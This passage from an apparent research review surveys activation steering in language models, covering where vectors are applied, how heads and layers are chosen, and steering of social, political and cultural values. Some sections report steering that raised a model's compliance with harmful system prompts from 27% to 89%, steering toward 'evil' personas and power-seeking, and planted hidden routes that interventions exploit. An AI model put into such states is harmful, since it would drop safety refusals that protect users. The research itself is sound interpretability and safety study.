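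How much the site mattered also depended on how easy the behaviour was to change. In Qwen, even a simple difference-of-means vector reduced sycophancy in every test answer when applied at a random 3% of heads, so it didn't need a good site.

### Results on new prompts

Those success rates come from the same prompts that supplied the steering vectors. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested the best-performing heads for each task on other datasets. Success rates there ranged from 10% to 30% for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse, depending on the model.

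Sycophancy had looked the easiest to change but transferred worst, which the prompts may explain. They contrasted a user who loves a haiku with one who hates it, so the vector probably represents the user's opinion. Adding it could make the model respond as though the user hated the haiku, and a sycophantic model would then criticize the haiku to agree with the user. If the vector does represent the wrong thing, adding it at a good site would not correct that. The new dataset also used experts' opinions about language technology, where a vector from opinions about haiku might not have the same effect.

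Steering every attention head with an unscaled vector often worked about as well as steering selected heads, on both the original and new prompts, although this varied by model and task. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that localization may not be strictly necessary for control. They expect it to matter more for finer distinctions or for steering several concepts at once, but did not test this.

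Steering every head was also sensitive to strength. In Qwen, doubling the strength reduced successful refusals from 94% to 6%, and the researchers saw some loss of fluency and relevance in other tests. When they steered only the 5% of heads chosen by patching, success stayed at 70% or more as the strength rose from 4 to 9. Steering a random 10% of heads was similarly tolerant of higher strengths, so this benefit may have come more from steering fewer heads than from steering the right ones.

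### Fluency can depend on the site even when control does not

A site can also be better because steering there does less damage. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless.

They compared activations under prompts that asked for a persona with activations under neutral prompts. In both models, the direction of this difference changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed stable. Within that layer, they scored each head by how much it contributed to the layer's overall difference:

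$$s_i = (d_i W_i) \cdot d$$

Here $d_i$ is the average difference in head $i$'s output, $W_i$ carries that output into the residual stream, and $d$ is the difference in the combined output of all the layer's heads. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen and three in layer 14 of Llama, which the researchers call style modulation heads, ranked highest for every persona. Switching off high-scoring heads in Qwen, starting with its three style modulation heads, sharply weakened the personas, while switching off random heads did not.

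Izawa and colleagues compared these three heads with broader sites, including the residual stream and the layer's combined attention output. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherency. The researchers varied the steering strength at each site and averaged the strongest persona effects that kept coherency at 80 or above. When they made Qwen humorous, the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the best broader site. They tested six personas, strengthening and suppressing each one, and the three heads did best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

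The researchers' explanation is that a vector taken from the residual stream contains much that is unrelated to the persona, and steering with it amplifies that material too. But the comparison changes several things at once, because each site has its own vector and three heads are a much narrower target than a whole layer. Steering three random heads to the same trade-off would help separate these effects. There is some evidence that the choice of heads mattered. When the researchers steered heads one at a time, those with higher scores tended to strengthen a persona more.

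The three exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening the evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona, where steering at the residual stream just after the attention heads worked better. The hallucination scores are hard to interpret because the coherency rating also penalizes made-up information. Heads of this kind were also less localized in two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, where they appeared in several layers.

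MMLU, a standard knowledge test, would not have revealed most of the damage. Scores changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Anyone comparing sites for fairness would therefore have to read or rate the generated answers.

The same three heads worked for all six personas, so heads found with one persona might be good sites for another. This is more encouraging for proxy tasks than most of the evidence, but the personas are closely related. System prompts produced all of them, and the heads may carry the general instruction to adopt a style, which fairness in hiring decisions need not depend on.

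Other studies found that side effects depend on the site. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026), which steered models to give more varied answers, found that steering could be stronger at attention outputs than at MLP outputs before quality collapsed. When Zavattari and colleagues trained Qwen to ask fewer unnecessary questions, a simulated supervisor had to step in about as often after training near the steering site as after training every layer (0.225 and 0.205 on their measure). However, training every layer removed more of the agent's useful questions. In other models they tested, a smaller edit was not always safer.

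### The same methods on other models

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *LocUS*, tested both ways of choosing heads on new combinations of model and task. The table shows how much steering changed the rate of toxic answers and the positive tone of film reviews. The aim was to reduce both. All three methods used a difference of means.

| Sites steered | Mistral 7B, toxicity | DeepSeek 7B, toxicity | Llama 8B, toxicity | Mistral 7B, tone | DeepSeek 7B, tone | Llama 8B, tone |
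|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | −75% | −82% | −79% | −60% | −45% | −53% |
| Heads chosen by probes | −57% | +38% | +10% | −30% | −69% | −73% |
| Style modulation heads | −68% | −93% | −12% | −12% | −32% | −23% |

Neither list of heads was reliably better than steering every layer. Steering the style modulation heads gave the best result of the three for toxicity in DeepSeek but did little in Llama. Steering the heads chosen by probes made both DeepSeek and Llama more toxic. These results don't contradict those of Izawa and colleagues, who studied personas rather than toxicity and tone, but they show how badly a selection method can fail outside the setting where it worked.

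Tallini and colleagues' own method changes the direction as well as the site. It selects heads whose outputs closely match words connected with the behaviour, then restricts the steering vector to the directions of those words. It reduced toxicity by 85% to 92%. When they tested the two parts separately in Mistral, steering only the selected heads reduced toxicity by 99%, and restricting the direction without selecting heads reduced it by 96%. Restricting the direction therefore made up for not choosing a site, without the kind of training that Wang and Veitch used.

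In DeepSeek, their full method cut sycophancy by 74%, but it also nearly doubled perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, from 10.7 to 20.4. MMLU scores barely changed. Izawa and colleagues found that perplexity often failed to track coherency, but a change this large is still a reason to check the text.

### The weaker the intervention, the more the site matters

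The choice of site can determine whether a weak intervention succeeds. An intervention can be weak because its vector is noisy, because it acts through only a few heads, or because a higher strength would degrade the text. A trained edit that acts through enough heads can succeed at many sites, because training can find a direction that later layers respond to.

Nobody has tested this rule across a wide range of behaviours, and the sycophancy results in Qwen show that how hard a behaviour is to change also matters. The rule also concerns control more than side effects. Edits at two sites may give equal control but do very different amounts of damage, and researchers have rarely compared the damage from trained edits.

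Localization doesn't always find a good site when one is needed. Choosing attention heads with probes gave useful sites for truthfulness, but it did worse than random selection for making Qwen refuse.

Niranjan and colleagues used simple vectors to steer fairness, so the site probably mattered. But the studies here give little support for choosing the site with an antonym task, because they selected heads using examples of the target behaviour. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues needed only 50 pairs of prompts per task to select heads this way. With thousands of pairs of fair and unfair answers, as Wang and Veitch had for truthfulness, one could train the edit and worry less about the site. With a few dozen pairs, one could still localize fairness directly, so a proxy task would be most useful when even a few dozen are hard to obtain.

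## Where have social values been steered, and how were the sites chosen?

Most researchers who steer social values choose their sites using hundreds or thousands of examples of the value they want to change. Of the researchers covered here, only Niranjan and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 XL, chose their sites with a task as remote from the target value as antonyms. The others differ in what they count as a value, and few checked whether another site would have worked as well.

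### What counts as a social value

The studies measure values in four ways:

- Schwartz's theory of basic values, from psychology, lists ten: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Its standard test, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes people and asks how much the respondent resembles each one.
- The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, trust, authority and similar topics. Researchers use its results to place each country on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and one from survival (a priority on security) to self-expression.
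- Measures of political ideology include the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and DW-NOMINATE, which places members of the US Congress on a liberal–conservative scale according to their votes.
- Simulated opinion polls ask a model to answer as many different people, then compare its answers with those of real people who have the same sex, religion, occupation and so on.

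None of these tests fairness between groups. A model could endorse equality on every questionnaire and still favour Christian applicants for a job.

### A layer sweep on a questionnaire

A model may express a value because of its training or because it is prompted to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, built a separate steering vector for each case, mainly in Qwen2.5 7B. They collected the model's answers to real users' queries, both without a system prompt and with one instructing it to prioritize a value such as security. Another model labelled which answers expressed the value, and each steering vector was the difference of means between the answers that did and those that did not.

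The researchers chose the layer with a sweep on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They steered each layer at ten strengths, from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores, which were highest in the middle layers. They then set the strength to 4, the highest strength that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points. Each layer's average therefore included six strengths they later ruled out, and a layer that does well at extreme strengths may not be the best at moderate ones.

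Steering looked much stronger when the model had to pick a rating than when it answered in its own words. In English, the vector for unprompted values raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.86 on a six-point scale, and the vector for prompted values raised them by 2.44, which are 37% and 49% of the scale's range. When the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of questionnaire and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 10, the gains were 1.03 and 1.12, or 10% and 11% of the range. Some of this difference could come from the change of scoring method.

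The prompted vector may do better on the questionnaire partly because it makes the model more obedient in general. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one, and the ten differences pointed in fairly similar directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.48). Adding the average of these differences made Qwen more likely to obey system prompts that urged it to comply with harmful requests, and their success rate on one test rose from 27% to 89%. A layer where the prompted vector gives high questionnaire scores could therefore be good for making a model follow instructions but only partly good for changing its values.

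### Probes for political ideology

In several studies of political ideology, researchers used probes to choose where to steer. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed attention heads for liberal and conservative perspectives, then steered along the directions the probes learned. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes in a similar way for sycophancy and found a small set of informative heads, mostly in the middle layers.

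Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on every head of Llama 3.1 8B to tell liberal statements from conservative ones. The best probe was 90% accurate. They steered the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total, using a difference of means. In English, this moved the model's position on the Political Compass Test in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the instructions.

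Vectors built from English text also shifted answers in four other languages, but sometimes made many answers unusable. When the researchers steered the model towards liberal answers in Turkish at the strength they used for English, the number of unusable answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. In English, the average never exceeded 1.4.

They compared 256 heads with 512 and tried three steering strengths, but these comparisons do not show whether the probes chose better heads than random selection would have. With so many heads, the choice may not have mattered much. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made Qwen refuse requests, a random 10% of heads worked about as well as heads chosen by patching.

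In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) chose a single layer instead. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe at each of its 32 layers to identify the author's party. The probes were near chance in the first layers, reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 14, and improved only slightly after that. Tam steered at layer 18 because the partisan direction was stable there and enough layers remained for the change to affect the text. The reasoning is sensible, but it is based on how well the probes could identify party and on the layer's depth, rather than on results from steering at other layers.

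Tam tried the vector on 150 unfinished sentences about policy and described the effects instead of scoring them. Two of the five published examples show a clear reversal. Steering left made the model write that "Medicare for All" would be more equitable, and steering right made it call the policy a nightmare for taxpayers. But the model argued against repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right. It also invented quotations from real politicians and commentators, even at the lowest strength. The examples include no unsteered text, so they don't show how far each continuation moved from the model's usual answer.

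In both studies, the probes learned to detect politics in text that other people wrote, while steering was meant to change what the model itself writes. This is a mild version of the proxy approach, since the proxy is far closer to the target than antonyms are to fairness. Still, the heads that detect a conservative statement may not be the ones that determine whether the model agrees with it. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang designed a related test of whether directions from DW-NOMINATE probes can be reused for other political tasks, such as detecting bias and simulating voters' preferences. It does not test whether sites can be reused.

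### Two comparisons with random layers

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, steered four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters towards twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. The Chinese government promotes the same twelve as core socialist values. The researchers wrote thousands of dilemmas based on topics from the *People's Daily*, each with one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it.

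For each value and layer, they averaged the activations for the two kinds of option and measured the distance between the averages:

$$D = \lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert$$

They steered the half of the layers with the largest $D$. The steering vector was the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1. Across four models and four languages, the models' ratings of the value-aligned choice rose by an average of 5.87 points out of 100. Gains ranged from 0.34 points for Qwen2.5 32B in Japanese to 19.85 for Mistral 7B in Chinese.

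The equality results are the closest to what Niranjan and colleagues attempted. In Qwen3 8B, steering raised the probability of the option that upholds equality from 65.5% to 76.1% in English, and from 66.2% to 72.5% in Chinese. An alternative called "Causal", which chose layers from differences at the last token, raised it by 7.2 percentage points in English but only 1.5 in Chinese. Both methods ranked layers by how much activations differed between the two options, so "Causal" does not refer to patching here.

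The researchers also tried other layers in Qwen3 8B:

| Layers steered | Change from an unsteered score of 97.38 |
|---|---|
| Half of the layers, chosen by $D$ | +1.62 |
| The same number of random layers | +0.48 |
| All layers | −4.99 |

The unsteered model scored within 2.62 points of the maximum, which limited what steering could add. Steering the chosen layers gained 62% of that, and steering random layers gained 18%. This favours the chosen layers, but the comparison may partly reflect differences in steering strength. Ranking layers by raw distance tends to favour late ones, where a push of fixed length is proportionally weaker. The random and all-layer versions were more likely to include early layers, and steering every layer also applied twice as many pushes.

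The other comparison comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*. They wanted models to reproduce the variety of answers in the World Values Survey. For each possible value of 13 attributes, such as sex, religion and social class, they built a vector from the model's answers in the role of someone with that value. To simulate each of 100 respondents, they added the vectors matching that respondent's attributes, along with random noise so that respondents with the same attributes would differ.

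To choose the sites, they injected each attribute at each of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers and kept the layer that brought the simulated answers closest to real ones. They measured closeness with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was 1.39 with direct questioning, 1.22 with a prompt describing the person, and 0.48 with the full method. The next table shows the results of changing the layers.

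| Where the attribute vectors were added | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each attribute | 0.48 |
| Every vector two layers earlier | 0.49 |
| Every vector two layers later | 0.55 |
| All vectors at 70% depth | 0.53 |
| All vectors at 80% depth | 0.69 |
| All vectors at 50% depth | 0.98 |
| Random layers, two draws | 1.05 and 1.41 |
| No attribute vectors | 0.97 |

Adding vectors at random layers gave worse results than adding none, which is the clearest evidence here that the site can matter for social attitudes. The exact layer mattered much less. Moving every vector by two layers changed little, and using one well-chosen depth for all of them worked nearly as well as making 13 separate choices. To explain their layers, Wang and colleagues suggest that early layers process family obligations and late ones handle status and ideology. The results can be explained without that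 much detail, since most of the benefit came from placing the vectors at roughly the right depth.

There were only two random draws, and the sweep used the same survey as the final test. The result held on four new samples of respondents, with divergences between 0.44 and 0.51, but those respondents answered the same questions. The researchers used layers at the same relative depths in the other models, which again worked better than placing everything at 70% depth, though only slightly in Mistral 24B (0.56 against 0.58).

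This method makes answers depend more on a person's social identity, which is almost the opposite of the goal of fairness. The layers it found might also be good places to weaken that dependence in a hiring decision, but a survey simulation can't test this.

### Steering one value moves another

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, replaced survey questions with dilemmas. For example, they asked whether the model would support its company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, rather than how important religion is. They wrote 600 scenarios about family, workplace and legal matters, then measured the probability of each answer, with the two options in random order.

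They built vectors from the difference between activations for opposite choices in the same situation. To choose the sites, they steered at one layer at a time on the training scenarios and kept the four layers with the strongest and most consistent effects:

| Model | Layers chosen | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8, 9, 11 and 12 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 to 15 | 34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 to 19 | 36 |

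Steering worked best together with a prompt that described a typical person from the target country. On the map formed by the two World Values Survey axes, unsteered Qwen was 3.59 units from India. The prompt alone reduced this distance to 2.40, and adding the steering vector reduced it to 0.63. Llama's distance fell only from 2.45 to 1.86. For Denmark, the same combination did not significantly improve Gemma. Dang and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each country on training scenarios, then tested on 300 new ones. They compared single layers in their search but did not test the final sets of four layers against random sets.

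The vectors rarely affected only the intended axis. To measure the spillover, the researchers divided the movement on the other axis by the movement on the intended one:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{intended}}|}$$

With vectors alone, $E$ averaged between 0.72 and 0.81 in the three models. For example, a vector that moved a model one unit towards self-expression would typically also move it about three-quarters of a unit on the traditional–secular axis.

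The two axes are also correlated across countries (r = 0.474), and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this pattern. That can explain only part of the spillover. If both axes have the same spread, this correlation predicts a movement of about 0.47 units on one for each unit on the other. Some of the rest may come from how the map is calculated. The researchers use factor analysis to convert answers to ten questions into two coordinates, and this can let one question affect both. A change in answers about abortion alone might therefore move a model along both axes.

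The results behind the average also differ widely between domains. In legal scenarios, a vector aimed at the survival–self-expression axis moved Gemma 2.3 units on the other axis at a strength of 0.2. For comparison, unsteered Gemma was 3.66 units from India on the map as a whole.

In Qwen, the same kind of vector moved workplace answers by 0.15 towards self-expression and legal answers by 0.22 towards survival. The overall change was only −0.0013, so if the three domains count equally, family answers must have moved by about 0.07 towards self-expression. Because the shifts nearly cancelled, the average doesn't show that the vector moved legal decisions in the wrong direction. Each domain had only 100 test scenarios, so the smaller shifts may include some noise.

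Llama's answers moved by similar amounts in all three domains, which the researchers describe as stability. But by their own sign convention, the answers moved 0.17 to 0.26 towards survival, while the vector should have pointed towards self-expression. Researchers looking for the layers with the largest effects also need to check the direction of those effects.

A better site might reduce the spillover, but it can't remove it if the vector itself mixes two values. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues similarly argue that measuring political opinions on a single axis can confuse different concepts. Tests of steering for fairness should therefore include decisions about several groups. A vector that reduces religious bias could increase a preference for one gender, and a single score would hide that increase.

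### Right on a questionnaire, wrong in a scenario

Questionnaire items usually cover one value at a time, whereas dilemmas set values against each other. Steering might make a model answer that religion is very important without making it choose religion over a colleague's freedom to pick their own holidays. Steering at a layer selected using a questionnaire could therefore have no effect on the model's answers to dilemmas.

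The answer format can also make steering look more successful than it is. A vector that makes a model choose higher numbers will raise its score on any scale where higher numbers indicate the value. This problem is especially likely in late layers, because steering there may change only which number or letter the model writes. In the rating test by Xu and colleagues, the model saw only the value-aligned choice and rated how well it matched its own choice, so a general tendency to agree would have looked like success. They also found improvements in free-form answers on a separate Chinese safety benchmark, so this tendency is less likely to explain the whole effect.

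Questionnaires can also make a useful site look ineffective. When Dang and colleagues asked their models the survey questions directly, Llama refused to answer 10% of the time with a short country prompt and 30% with a detailed one. About 40% of Qwen's answers stayed at 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. Steering could change a model's preferences without changing answers like these. Survey questions also rarely specify a setting, so they could not have revealed that a vector pushed Qwen's workplace and legal decisions in opposite directions.

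People's survey answers do not reliably predict their choices in scenarios either. Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese participants the ten survey questions and matching dilemmas. Their answers to the two were clearly related for six topics, including religion, authority and homosexuality, but not for happiness, national pride, signing petitions or the priority of security over self-expression. For trust, one of the six, the correlation was negative (−0.30), so participants who gave more trusting survey answers tended to choose the trusting option less often. A model that answers the survey and the dilemmas differently may therefore be responding to differences between the tests rather than behaving inconsistently.

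A site chosen on a questionnaire can still work on other tasks. The vectors that Han and colleagues tuned on their questionnaire also strengthened the intended values in answers to dilemmas. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and steering towards benevolence reduced it. So a questionnaire can be a reasonable way to narrow down the layers, as long as the final choice is based on decisions like those one wants to change.

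### Small gains in cultural knowledge

The best layer can also change with the format when the content stays similar. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition on cultural knowledge. A typical question is which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. A model can answer questions about what people in Ireland value correctly without sharing those values.

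The team built a vector for each language from ordinary sentences, hoping that steering a model towards a language would help it recall facts about the associated culture. They used Qwen2.5 72B and chose layer 26 based on its results on the competition's development data. The steered system answered 86.96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, placing the team seventh of 17.

Steering contributed little to that score. Average gains over the unsteered model stayed below 0.5 percentage points. The largest gains for individual combinations of language and region were 1.5 points, and some combinations got worse. In later tests, the best layers were all far from layer 26. For multiple-choice questions, the best layer was 2 with a prompt that named the region and 3 with a general prompt. For short written answers, the best layers were 8 and 7, respectively.

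The gains are so small that the differences between layers could be partly noise. Random vectors of the same strength had almost no effect on average, so the language vectors did change the answers, but they didn't reliably improve them. One likely reason for the weak results is that the vectors encode language, while the questions are about culture. Spanish-speaking regions, for example, shared a vector even though their customs differ. Veselovsky and colleagues got much larger effects with vectors built from statements about where the user lives.

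### How the sites were chosen

| Way of choosing the site | Study | Other sites tested |
|---|---|---|
| Patching on antonyms | Niranjan and colleagues | None |
| Probes for politics in other people's text | Gurgurov and colleagues, Tam | A larger set of heads in the first study |
| Sweep on a values questionnaire | Han and colleagues | Every layer |
| Sweep on survey answers | Wang and colleagues | Every layer, random layers, shifted layers and fixed depths |
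| Sweep on training scenarios | Dang and colleagues | Every layer, one at a time |
| Size of the activation difference on value dilemmas | Xu and colleagues | Random layers and all layers |
| Sweep on cultural knowledge questions | Al Ghussin and colleagues | Every layer |

None of these results compares proxy-chosen with target-chosen sites for a social value, and only the antonym study's sites come from activation patching. Political ideology would be a convenient first case for such a comparison. The 256 heads that Gurgurov and colleagues found with liberal and conservative statements could serve as the proxy-chosen list. For a target-chosen list, one could prompt the model to answer the Political Compass Test as a liberal and as a conservative, patch each head from one run into the other, and keep the 256 that change the answers most. Steering the heads in both lists, and in several random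 lists of the same size, would show how much less effective steering is when the heads are chosen by proxy.

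## Why do localization and control come apart?

For several reasons, localization can fail to predict where steering works. Some of these follow from simple arithmetic, researchers have demonstrated others in particular models, and a few are still guesses.

### Two heads with different weights

Suppose that two heads, with outputs $a$ and $b$, affect both an antonym score and a fairness score:

$$\text{antonyms} = 2a + 0.5b, \qquad \text{fairness} = 0.2a + 1.5b$$

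Heads $a$ and $b$ both output 1 in the clean run of the antonym task and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring $a$ raises the antonym score by 2 and restoring $b$ raises it by 0.5, so patching ranks $a$ first. But adding one unit at $a$ raises the fairness score by only 0.2, compared with 1.5 at $b$. Raising the fairness score by 1.5 through $a$ would take 7.5 units, which would also raise the antonym score by 15.

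Patching on fairness itself can still rank the heads wrongly for steering, because a patching score multiplies a head's weight by how much its output differs between the two prompts. If a pair of fairness prompts changes $a$ by 10 and $b$ by 0.1, restoring $a$ raises the fairness score by 0.2 × 10 = 2, while restoring $b$ raises it by 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Patching again ranks $a$ first, although a push of the same size raises the fairness score 7.5 times as much at $b$ as at $a$.

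This arithmetic shows only that such a mismatch is possible. It is unknown whether the same heads have such different weights for antonyms and fairness, but the heads that Pandey switched off in Gemma 2 2B show a similar contrast. Without them, sycophancy nearly tripled while accuracy at judging facts barely changed.

### Fifteen layers that share the work

Suppose a model prefers one answer to another by 18 logits, and fifteen layers each add 1.2 to this lead. Removing any one layer leaves a lead of 16.8, and removing any fourteen still leaves 1.2, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who removes one layer at a time will give every layer the same score: zero if they count how often the answer changes, or 1.2 if they measure how far the lead falls.

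Steering may still be easy in such a model, because a vector that lowers the lead by 19 could change the answer when applied at any of many layers. Cancelling only what one layer writes would have almost no effect, which is roughly what happened with Phi-4's sign errors.

Two heads can also back each other up, so that either is enough to produce the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. Corrupting one head at a time overlooks both, because the other still produces the answer. Restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so they can be identified that way instead. The two authors also warn that a yes-or-no measure can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the model over the threshold.

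### Later layers can make up for a missing part

A backup can also become active only after another component fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from unrelated prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Later MLPs that normally lower the probability of the top answer also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

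If a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit, but other parts of the model make up for 70% of that when the head is removed, it would appear to add only 0.3. It would then rank below a head that adds 0.4 and has no backup.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was partial and varied greatly. For the same head, later components could restore almost nothing on one word and more than the head's original effect on another.

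Some of this repair happens because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the final step that computes the logits. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling leaves everything that remains larger than before. For example, if a head supplies 0.5 of a logit of 15 and removing it makes the rescaling 2% stronger, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

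Nobody knows why the rest of the repair happens. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work without those parts, but they call this conjecture. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers refine the answer in turn, so a later head can do what an earlier one has left undone. They also note that some basic heads seem to have no backup, which is evidence against this explanation.

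These experiments show that self-repair can distort a ranking, but they do not test whether it also counteracts steering. The closest evidence is in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled what one layer added to the residual stream, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against it.

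Patrawala and colleagues estimated that the next layer would cancel small changes in some directions almost completely and increase those in others by about half. If steering vectors behave the same way, the next layer could cancel one vector and amplify another of the same length added at the same site. The researchers suggest that steering may need high strengths partly to overcome this correction, but they did not test this by steering. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, so it probably doesn't explain Phi-4's resistance or the poor fairness results in GPT-2 XL.

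### Restoring an activation is different from adding a vector

Patching inserts an activation that occurs naturally, but a steering vector may be far larger than the difference between the activations on any two ordinary prompts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares patching and steering at the same site.

The researchers tested function vectors on two tasks: turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model, and translating from English to Spanish in a Llama model. Each test began with a prompt whose worked examples had shuffled answers. They then changed the residual stream at the last token and measured how far this shifted the model's output towards the right answer. For reference, they restored the activations from the prompt with unshuffled answers at the chosen layer and every later one, which produced the right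 answer for all 64 prompts in each model. The table gives the other effects as percentages of the effect of this restoration.

| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the natural activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |

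At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering worked well here, although patching at this layer alone would have suggested that the site was useless.

The natural activation may have had so little effect because the chosen layers, 7 and 8, are early. At that point, the last token's activation probably contained little information about the task, and later heads would still have added the wrong information from the shuffled examples. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that most of the heads used to build GPT-J's function vectors come after the layer where adding the vector works well.

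The large vectors worked more selectively in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other directions of the same length had little effect or a negative one. In Qwen, three other directions built from task prompts had effects of 61% to 67%, slightly more than the function vector, and a random direction had an effect of 17.5%. At least in Qwen, the function vector's success is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction for the past tense.

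Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so their results do not show how common such mismatches are. The results are still the clearest demonstration that patching and steering can give conflicting results at the same site.

A natural-sized change can also be enough. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track the state of a small puzzle and write it down after each move. They then changed the activations at one written state to represent a different state, without changing the text. The edit used the average difference between the two states, so it inserted roughly what the model would have produced by itself. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind,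 so later steps in this experiment used the information held at the edited site.

A function vector also worked in 64% of cases on the first version of the puzzle. It was more than twice as long as the successful edit and pointed in a largely different direction. Two interventions can therefore produce the same answer by changing different things inside the model.

### Can steering use routes the model normally doesn't?

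Unusual activations can cause effects that no ordinary prompt would. Even patching can create such activations if it copies only part of an activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose every natural activation is a pair of numbers within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the natural range.

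Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions also move activations out of their natural range in real models. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such routes in four language models to test how easily interventions find them. The planted routes were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. One task was to change whether a model continued a sentence about a king or queen with "he" or "she". When they trained an intervention on models with the more detectable types of planted route, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those routes.

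In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of using such a route, which is good reason not to assume that most steering works this way. But in Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task showed those signs when the researchers barred the intervention from using the directions that normally carry the information. Their test could also miss routes in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

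Hidden routes might explain why Wang and Veitch's trained edits worked at random heads, since training is good at finding any route that produces the desired answer. This explanation is a guess, and Hase and colleagues' idea that an edit at one layer can override the others is also a hypothesis.

### One token can miss a behaviour that takes a whole response

According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), almost all research on the inner workings of language models uses tasks with single-token answers, as the antonym studies do. The paper proposes measuring longer answers either one token at a time or as a whole.

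The first token of a longer answer may contain little of the behaviour. A written assessment of a job applicant might begin with "The" whether or not it treats the applicant fairly. Similarly, if a model splits numbers into digits, 41 and 47 begin with the same token, so a measure based on that token cannot tell them apart. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values from bar charts, avoids this problem by adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that single-token measures are often too narrow for behaviours such as following instructions, which a model has to keep up throughout its response.

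Steering can also work at first and then fail. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself and returned to the question while the steering vector was still active. A measure based on the first token would have counted these cases as successes, but they are too rare to explain much of the gap between localization and control.

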